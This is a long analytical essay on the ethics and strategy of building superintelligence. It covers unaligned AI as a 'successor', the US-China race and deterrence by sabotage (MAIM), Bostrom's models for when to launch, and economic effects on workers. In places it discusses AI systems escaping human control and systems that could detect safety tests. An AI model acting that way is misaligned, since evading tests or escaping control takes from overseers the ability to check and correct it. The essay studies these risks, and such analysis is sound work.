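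Shiller says it is very reasonable to doubt that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could know they had been created. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because if humans died out and their successors only acted as if they were happy, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Someone who holds the person-affecting view can also reject his principle, since it requires existing people to give something up for beings who need never exist.

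Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after we die. This reason for creating them doesn't require humans to disappear.

Unlike Shiller's successors, an AI that escaped human control would not have been carefully designed to have a good life. Paul Christiano considered this harder case in a 2018 essay, asking when people should be happy for an unaligned AI to flourish on its own terms. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be at least 90 percent as valuable as aligned AI.

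When pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing might make up for 25 percent of what humanity would lose by failing to align it. He was very unsure, and thought more reflection could lower the figure to 0 or raise it above 90 percent.

Christiano's example of a possible good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth. Its creators could observe its members' behaviour and then give them control of the real world. He calls the plan implausible. The creators would have to predict how these beings would behave with far more power than they had ever had, which might be as hard as aligning an AI.

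*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* criticises the common assumption that unaligned AI would have little value. It traces this to a stereotype of an AI with alien or random preferences that turns everything into paper clips. The stereotype may be misleading, but a less alien AI could still have a bad life or make others' lives bad. If it didn't care about suffering, it might create huge numbers of conscious workers and have no reason to treat them well. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds could make it possible to produce misery, as well as happiness, with very few resources.

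Christiano would strongly prefer aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. People who kept control could think longer and still hand over power later, but they might never be able to take it back from an AI.

Giving weight to the AI's welfare would make some risks look more acceptable. In the earlier example, a government without a rival should build a superintelligence only if the risk of losing control was below one in three. If it cared impartially about AI and humans, and took Christiano's 25 percent at face value, it would value loss of control at 37.5, a quarter of the 150 it hoped for, rather than at zero. The threshold would then rise to about 44 percent. A government that cared only about its own citizens would have no reason to change its threshold.

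## The view that the first country to build it wins

If people kept control of a superintelligence, they could put it to work on weapons, medicines and factories, whether or not the machine itself benefited. Some influential Americans conclude that the first country to have one would dominate all the others. They also think a rival's victory would be intolerable, so they want the United States to build one first.

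Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for this view in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. That October Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap*. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, modeled on the project that built the atomic bomb. In September 2026 Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and claimed that America was already "leading China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues report.

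### The case for being first

A superintelligence could do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, each cleverer than any human. Aschenbrenner thinks it could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition fought the world's fourth-largest army. The Iraqis had at least as many troops and tanks and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. In Aschenbrenner's view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and if AI improved fast enough, a few months might be enough.

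Robots would then take over factory work, and he thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30 percent would be nearly fourteen times as large after ten years, while one growing at 3 percent would be only a third larger. The leader could then make far more weapons than its rivals, and better ones.

Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory because superintelligence could keep a dictator in power for good. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or join a revolt. A ruler whose robots obeyed only him wouldn't have that problem. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, so he wants a world in which people can go on disagreeing about them and correcting their mistakes.

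He doesn't think America's lead is safe. He wrote in 2024 that China could probably make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years, and that in a decade it had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought China could steal technology it couldn't develop itself.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead long enough that some of it can be used for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, but if it were only two months ahead, it would expect its rival to overtake it during such a pause.

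Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe two more arguments for racing before they reject it. One is that if advanced AI would cure diseases and make people richer, it would be better to have it sooner. The other is that researchers may need to study more capable systems before they can learn how to make such systems safe. These are reasons to want advanced AI soon, but they don't show that it matters which country builds it.

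### What a decisive advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would let the leading country overpower all others only under two conditions. Its military power would have to grow very fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own, or see where it was leading and interfere in time. The country would also have to be able to defeat nuclear retaliation, since a rival that can still destroy its enemy's cities can deter an attack even if its army is much weaker.

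*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that leaves the enemy's nuclear deterrent in place. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure might provide it. The paper calls a larger advantage, one that would leave rivals at the winner's mercy, a "strategic monopoly". Only the monopoly is decisive. Subnuclear dominance would still be very useful, especially against countries without nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed rival could probably survive losing the race.

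The Commission's proposal fits this argument badly because the Commission asked for AGI. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by leading its development. A country that built it second but used it better could gain more than the country that built it first.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses faster growth alongside the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every defence. Growth alone would give a country a decisive advantage only if it stayed ahead for many years or stopped its rival from following. Suppose two countries start out equal, one begins growing at 30 percent a year instead of 3 percent, and the other does the same twelve months later. The leader's economy would be about 26 percent larger, and would stay that far ahead while both grew at the same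 rate. Many countries live safely beside neighbours that are richer by more than that.

### Electricity, cars and the bomb

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that no country won electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread in much the same way.

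Alexander expects a country two years behind in AI to have somewhat worse AI rather than none. He compares AI to the stealth bomber, which left America's rivals with planes that were slightly easier to detect. He thinks the atomic bomb was different because a country either had it or didn't, and when America invented it, its rivals had no bomb that could destroy half a city.

He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so fast that China could turn a six-month lead into a vast technological advantage overnight. But he thinks such an AI would almost certainly escape control, because nobody would have time to fix one version before the next arrived. He therefore objects to people who dismiss the danger because AI is an ordinary technology but also say that America must win the race. Losing the race matters much less if AI is ordinary, and if it isn't, the danger deserves far more attention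 than they give it.

This is a good objection to anyone who holds both views, but Aschenbrenner doesn't. He expects a fast jump, takes the danger seriously, and thinks a large lead would leave time to deal with it. Alexander also doubted that AI would improve itself so quickly, because computing power often limits progress. That doubt is less convincing now that coding agents do much of the engineering at AI companies, although this is still far from an overnight leap.

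Latecomers have also fared worse than the example of electricity suggests. Britain industrialised before China, and its steamships helped it win the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 and take Hong Kong. China eventually got steam engines, but too late for that war. The same may not hold for superintelligence, because Britain was decades ahead and China had no way to destroy London.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through a long series of capability levels. A decisive advantage may require a lead of fifteen levels, which would be hard to get if rivals were only one or two behind. Supporters of racing seem to assume that, at some point in the series, a lead of one level is enough.

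Rivals can stay close by training their own systems on a leading model's answers or by stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level would stop a determined major power. They say experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and that no quick fix would get them to level four or five. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Aschenbrenner agrees that theft would be easy and wants American companies to tighten their security at once. Until they do, American spending on AI would also pay for some of China's progress.

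### Could anything defeat nuclear retaliation?

Fearon objects that a country can deter an attack if it is able to destroy some of the attacker's cities, even if it can't win battles. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he points out that it could do this without missiles, for instance by smuggling bombs into those cities beforehand. Many of its possible countermeasures wouldn't need superintelligence.

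Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel as a sign of what missile defence can do. By his account, Iran launched 300 missiles, and Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of them. This was an excellent result against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had carried nuclear ones, the remaining three could each have destroyed a city.

He expects a superintelligence to do much better than that. Besides finding submarines, it might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and send in mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons before anyone could launch them. It might also find a method that no human has thought of. But the attacker would have to be confident that all this would work the first time, since a single failure could mean losing a city.

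Fearon replies that if we assume superintelligence could have any power that physics allows, racing makes no sense either. Nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power, so the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Supporters of racing can make a weaker claim, that a 10 percent chance of losing the nuclear deterrent is reason enough to worry. Fearon answers that the chance is too small to justify an intensive arms race, which has its own dangers.

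His argument is much less comforting for countries without nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that couldn't disarm China might still let its owner dictate terms to Brazil or Indonesia. That would be a large gain for the winner, but not the threat to national survival that Aschenbrenner describes.

An article from LawAI, a think tank that works on AI law, argues that the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact, and that an AGI that threatens deterrence puts international security in grave danger no matter who wins.

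### War, loss of control and power at home

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. They argue that this advantage would make the race very hard to win, because it would create three barriers: war with rivals, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning country.

If China believed that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack the project before America could finish it. It might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, and hope that America wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this risk. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. America might hide the project, but it would struggle to hide the chips and the electricity.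 Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, in which case the race would be too close for America to slow down for safety.

The comfortable lead Aschenbrenner wants would also give China the most reason to attack. He accepts that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially.

Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on the same danger. They argue that if a country made a bid for monopoly, its rivals would sabotage it, because they would be at risk whether that country kept control of its AI or lost it. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading the AI's training to bombing data centres. Because every major power knows this, none would dare to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating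 reply.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. Governments could make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and companies could build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues object only to the bid for monopoly, and still want America to compete by making its own chips and using AI in its armed forces.

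Governments have seldom carried out attacks like this, even when the threat was easier to understand. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that America considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds the example of North Korea, which bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He also says MAIM works only if each side expects the other to recognise a bid for superintelligence and respond. Even successful sabotage might delay a rival by only a few months.

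Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or America going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, though either might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. To take that risk, China would also have to expect a terrible defeat if America built superintelligence first, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects the arguments for and against the premise that China expects this.

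A government could take superintelligence seriously enough to compete but not seriously enough to risk nuclear war. If Chinese leaders saw a 20 percent chance that America would gain a decisive advantage, they might spend heavily on their own project without attacking anyone. A race is therefore less certain to lead to war than Katzke and Futerman suggest, although even a small chance of nuclear war is a grave risk to take.

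Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, losing control of it becomes more dangerous, since an escaped system could defeat any army sent to stop it. They also think loss of control becomes more likely, because a jump fast enough to leave rivals behind would leave little time for safety research, but they don't estimate the probability. Competition could also weaken the safeguards companies already have. According to Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House volume, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their 2025 safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

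America could also keep control of its AI and beat China, yet stop being a democracy. Whoever commanded a system that could defeat foreign armies could use it against other Americans too, and if they had built it quickly and in secret, voters would have had no say in how to restrain them. Aschenbrenner wants America to win mainly because it is a democracy, so that reason would no longer hold.

If a country had an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three barriers, and those chances were independent, it would have only about a 50 percent chance of getting past all three, and it would still have to finish first.

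### What the winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what America would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China. China would know that AGI was possible, would have some idea how to build it, and would treat catching up as an emergency. America could hack or bomb the Chinese project, or share the technology to persuade China to stop competing. It could also enjoy a year of rapid growth and then lose its lead.

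Gwern suspects that supporters of racing haven't decided which of these options they want, and that a real government would avoid the drastic ones when the time came. America, for example, had a nuclear monopoly for four years. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow while America still had the advantage. Gwern calls this a viable plan for keeping nuclear supremacy, except that America was never going to carry it out.

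If superintelligence gave America a decisive advantage within the year, America could order its rivals to stop building their own. Aschenbrenner would prefer to offer them a deal. Once it was clear that America would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. He says America did something similar with nuclear technology, and that no other approach has worked. But America's early lead didn't stop its main rival, the Soviet Union, from getting the bomb, and Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

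Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's deal would come about. China would have to hold off from attacking while it fell behind. America would then have to frighten China into accepting the terms, or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing can accept many of these objections and still reply that if America stops alone, China will win. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how strong this reply can be. Suppose America thinks building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build one. If America considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it should build one.

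The example leaves out the risk of war. If building superintelligence also carried a 15 percent risk of a ruinous war, the chance of at least one of the two disasters would be about 24 percent, and America should hold back. It should also hold back if it thought extinction was much worse than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

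Alexander thinks defeat would be more bearable than that. He expects a superintelligence to create such abundance that rulers would have little reason to mistreat anyone. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with a superintelligence. But rulers also persecute people for their beliefs, and if this ruler did, his victims would have no way to resist.

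A treaty could in principle remove each country's fear that the other would build superintelligence first, but Aschenbrenner thinks cheating would be too tempting. Cold War treaties left America and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little. If both had agreed to have none, the first to cheat would have had the only bomb. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, he expects a ban on superintelligence to be as fragile as a ban on all nuclear weapons. With slower progress, a country that cheated would gain less before others noticed and responded.

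It also isn't clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". America has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it thought its survival depended on staying ahead.

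Aschenbrenner expected China to start slowly and then make an extraordinary effort once AI's importance became obvious, so its restraint to date doesn't prove him wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they argue that China isn't certain to race, and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. If a few months' lead would be decisive, America might learn too late that China had begun. But if AI advances more gradually, America could watch for signs of a Chinese crash programme and start its own without losing much.

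## The view that most people alive today would gain

For someone who expects to die of cancer or old age, whether anyone builds superintelligence in time may matter more than which country builds it, though supporters of racing care a great deal about the country. If a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse ageing, people in the country that lost the race might gain more from it than from any national victory.

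Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case for this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of argument and asks what would be best for only those people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Building superintelligence is like an operation that might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because people alive today would still face death if they refused the gamble.

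### A longer life against the risk of sudden death

The average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

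Let x be the risk that launching a superintelligence today would kill everyone at once. If people would live another 40 years on average without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. That means x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

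The general form of the condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life became twice as good, the 33 percent limit would rise to 67 percent. Someone who doubts that anything will stop ageing could still accept a high risk if they expected life to become much better.

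The 97 percent figure is less shocking than it looks, because it comes from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Someone facing a 97 percent chance of death would also want to know whether waiting could reduce the risk.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research makes a launch less risky each year, but some people die in the meantime. If the risk today is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, but a launch would have saved them only half the time, so the delay itself lowers their chance of survival by about 1.25 points. They should wait, because the gain is larger than the loss. The gain and loss are equal once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, which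 takes a little over nine years.

The best date to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

In this formula p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it (about 0.105 if research removes a tenth each year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong gives these waiting times, among others:

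| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

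The wait should be longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because fast research soon makes a launch safe enough and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. Oddly, this means that with a 50 percent risk, a developer whose safety team is getting almost nowhere should launch at once, while one whose team is doing well should wait. This reasoning holds if nothing can speed up the research, but the first developer would do better to hire more researchers.

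People who care less about the distant future should accept less risk. If they discount it by 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years now, and the 40 years they already expect are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. In the example with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the best delay before launching rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

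If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Impatient people don't want to risk the years they have, but they also don't want to put off something better, so if the improvement is large enough, their impatience favors launching sooner. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching at once would be best only if the risk were below about 34 percent. At higher risk, a short wait would improve people's chances of living to enjoy it.

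Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. The best wait before launch in the example then rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, and launching at that point still carries about a 21 percent risk of extinction.

### Fast development, then a pause

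The models so far assume that anyone could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom then separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help them.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take more time over deploying it. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI arrives, the rate jumps to 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, falls to 25 percent for another year, and then slows further. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk is about 15 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent, a developer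 who could skip the five-year wait for AGI should do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, because nobody has built the system yet. Bostrom gives a plausible reason to expect one, but his rates are guesses. He also models safety tests and finds that the best policy is to launch early if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Such tests would be less informative if the system could detect them.

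A race would make a late pause difficult. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading developer using its lead to work on safety, because this requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says leads are now only a few months, which is shorter than the best pause in the example. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he suggests, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and perhaps let inspectors check compliance. He is warier of longer bans, which might never end or might drive the work into secret or military projects.

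Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has a reason to want fast progress, but much less reason to want one country to beat another. A narrow win might be worse for them than a slower joint project if the winner didn't dare to pause.

### Who should be in a hurry

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and often less time to live. An 85-year-old, for example, is less able than a healthy 20-year-old to wait ten years for a safer launch. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would also choose an earlier date.

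Bostrom disputes the argument that society should protect the young from the risk because people who reach 70 have already had a full life. He thinks this idea reflects the pain and loneliness of old age now, and wouldn't apply if people could be young again. Even now, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

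The case for hurrying would be much weaker if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They might sensibly wait 50 years for a safe launch, because they would lose less by waiting that long than they would now by waiting ten years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because ordinary AI tools might help to find one, and people should consider the alternatives before accepting the risks of superintelligence.

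### If only some people get the longer life

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone gets the 1,400 years. He says citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves the question of who benefits out of his paper. A LessWrong commenter posting as smith sfu ca asks why we should assume that everyone would live longer, since elites might capture the treatments, some countries might be shut out, and access might spread slowly.

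Bostrom's simple model is easy to extend to such cases, though the sums that follow are not his. Let f be the share of people who get 1,400 years, while everyone else keeps 40. After a successful launch, the average is 40 + 1,360f years, so launching raises average life expectancy if the risk is below:

1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360f)

The limit is 94 percent if half of humanity gets the treatment, hardly lower than before. It falls to 77 percent if a tenth of people get it and to 25 percent if one in a hundred does. A very dangerous launch can therefore look worthwhile on average even when nearly everyone goes without the treatment.

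The people left out should refuse any risk, because they get the same 40 years if the launch succeeds and lose them if it fails. If nobody knew who would get the treatment and everyone had a one-in-ten chance, they could all agree to a risk of up to 77 percent. But a billionaire in California and a farmer in Chad can each make a good guess about whether they would get it.

A launch could still benefit people who don't live longer if it improved their lives in other ways. By Bostrom's general formula, someone whose life became twice as good should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If it became only 10 percent better, the limit would be about 9 percent.

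Delay matters much less than permanent exclusion. If a treatment took 20 years to reach a poor country, about 61 percent of the people there would live to receive it, assuming they die at the average rate in Bostrom's model. Their life expectancy at launch would be about 865 years, and they should accept a risk of up to 95 percent. The claim that most people would gain therefore depends mainly on whether the treatment ever reaches them, which makes schemes to share the gains very important to it. Most 80-year-olds, however, would die before a treatment delayed by 20 years reached them.

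### Future people, and people nobody has asked

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!* for leaving out people who don't exist yet. The omission was surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the idea that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He showed in a 2003 paper that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

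Leaving out future people changes the result a lot. Take the example in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and suppose people cared about humanity's survival as much as about 1,400 more years of their own lives. The best wait would rise from 9 years to 17, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 8 percent.

A commenter on LessWrong objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Under the simple model, a project with a 1 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life would indeed be worth pursuing, even if it had a 34 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise did nothing.

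Bostrom says in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter defends the person-affecting view, saying it is close to what most people care about: themselves, their families and their friends. The commenter cites falling birth rates as evidence that few people put their descendants first. But parents with only one child may still care a great deal about that child's future.

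*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to weaken the argument from future people in another way. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a dead planet, but an AI that did so might build its own civilisation and spread into space, which the essay calls a "catastrophe of replacement". This argument gives people who care about the long-term future a reason to hurry only if they think the AI's civilisation would be worth nearly as much as ours, and it might contain no conscious beings at all.

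Häggström also complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. They may want their grandchildren to grow up, or want the world to go on. Bostrom argues that love for one's family roughly cancels out, since the old would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and the young would hurry for the sake of their grandparents. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis.

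Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Bostrom told a commenter with a similar worry that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that working out the risks can help the patient decide. He also expects whatever process settles the matter to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate. He is probably right, but this hardly answers Häggström, who is asking for a better process.

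Another LessWrong exchange concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter points out that killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the simple model. Bostrom answers that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and wasn't meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Most people would agree, but accepting this reply means accepting that life expectancy alone can't settle the question.

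Finally, Häggström charges that Bostrom can make a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he also offers the harbour slogan as a practical upshot. He has conceded on LessWrong that people may well quote the work this way, and says he has no special talent for staying on message. Politicians who want to speed up AI will remember the slogan more easily than the assumptions behind it.

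### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI does all the work and makes the decisions, because waiting for humans would hold growth back. Consumption then grows by 5 to 40 percent a year, unless the AI has the wrong goals, in which case everyone dies at once.

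The risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 20 percent a year and a discount rate of 1 percent, a planner acting for everyone should accept a risk of up to 59 percent if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. But if well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, the limit in Growiec and Prettner's main example is about one in 150,000. They consider the ceiling more realistic and conclude that the planner would often prefer not to build such an AI.

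They also calculate how long humanity would have to survive for the growth to be worth certain extinction afterward. With the same growth and discount rates, it would have to survive about 104 years without a ceiling and nearly 1,200 years with one.

The one-in-150,000 figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends heavily on how well off people are assumed to be at the start. In the version with a ceiling, well-being is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, the level at which life is no better than death. The published figures imply that people start at about 47,000 times subsistence, so they are already 99.998 percent of the way to the ceiling and have almost nothing to gain. If they started at 50 times subsistence instead, the limit would be about 0.6 percent, which is still low but roughly 900 times higher.

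Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied a related problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Bostrom, Jones's planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. (Growiec and Prettner, who also cite later work by Jones, describe the risk as occurring only once.) The best running time again depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value. But if AI also makes people less likely to die of other causes, the planner should tolerate far more risk.

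Bostrom's conclusion differs from Growiec and Prettner's largely because they assume different gains from AI. In Bostrom's model, AI gives people more years of life, and he assumes that extra years lose their value slowly. In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI gives people more goods, and a tenth car is worth much less than a tenth decade of life. The models also differ in what extinction would take away. Bostrom's average person would die in 40 years even without superintelligence, while Growiec and Prettner's planner would lose consumption that would otherwise grow forever.

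Growiec and Prettner add that a few heads of AI companies may make the choice, and their past success suggests that they are less afraid of risk than most people. These executives are also rich, so more consumption would do little for them if the economists are right about the ceiling, though it could help the poor a great deal. In the same model, someone living at only twice the subsistence level should accept a risk of about 16 percent, provided that the growth reached them.

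## The view that a few owners or rulers would take most of the gains

Even if people keep control of superintelligence and it makes the world much richer, the gains might not reach the poor. Most adults live on their own wages or a relative's, and a machine that could do any job would compete with workers for every job. The income could go to the machines' owners, and a government that no longer needed people as workers or taxpayers might feel little pressure to pass any of it on.

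### A machine that works for two dollars an hour

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour, and a machine can do the same work for $2 an hour. Nobody will pay her more than $2 for long, because an employer who did would lose business to one who used the machine. She can look for another job, but if machines can do every job at that price, no other job will pay her more for long either.

She may not be able to live on $2, because she needs food and somewhere to sleep. A machine needs electricity and repairs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites the researcher Matthew Barnett, who argues that people have a higher "biologically imposed minimum wage" than AIs and that competition could push people's pay below it.

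Competition determines who gets the $18 that the machine saves. If many firms sell bookkeeping, they will cut their prices until clients pay little more than the machine costs, so the clients will keep most of the saving. If one company controls all the capable machines, it can charge $19 and keep nearly all of the saving as rent. In both cases, the $2 that the machine costs goes to the owners of chips, power stations and land.

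Lower prices would help the bookkeeper too. If everything she bought was machine-made and became 90 percent cheaper, her $2 would buy as much as $20 did before. But if she used to spend half her pay on goods and half on housing, and housing costs stayed the same, she would need $1 for the goods and $10 for the housing, and she would have only $2. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) warns that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages, because it is harder to increase the supply of land and raw materials than of computers.

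The result changes if some of the work still needs a person. Suppose a legal case takes a lawyer ten hours at $100 an hour, and machines take over nine of those hours at $2 an hour, but the law requires a human for the remaining hour, in court. The case now costs $118 instead of $1,000. If the lower price brings in more than ten times as many cases, lawyers will have more work than before and can charge more. If it brings in only three times as many, lawyers will have 30 percent of their old hours and will have to compete for them.

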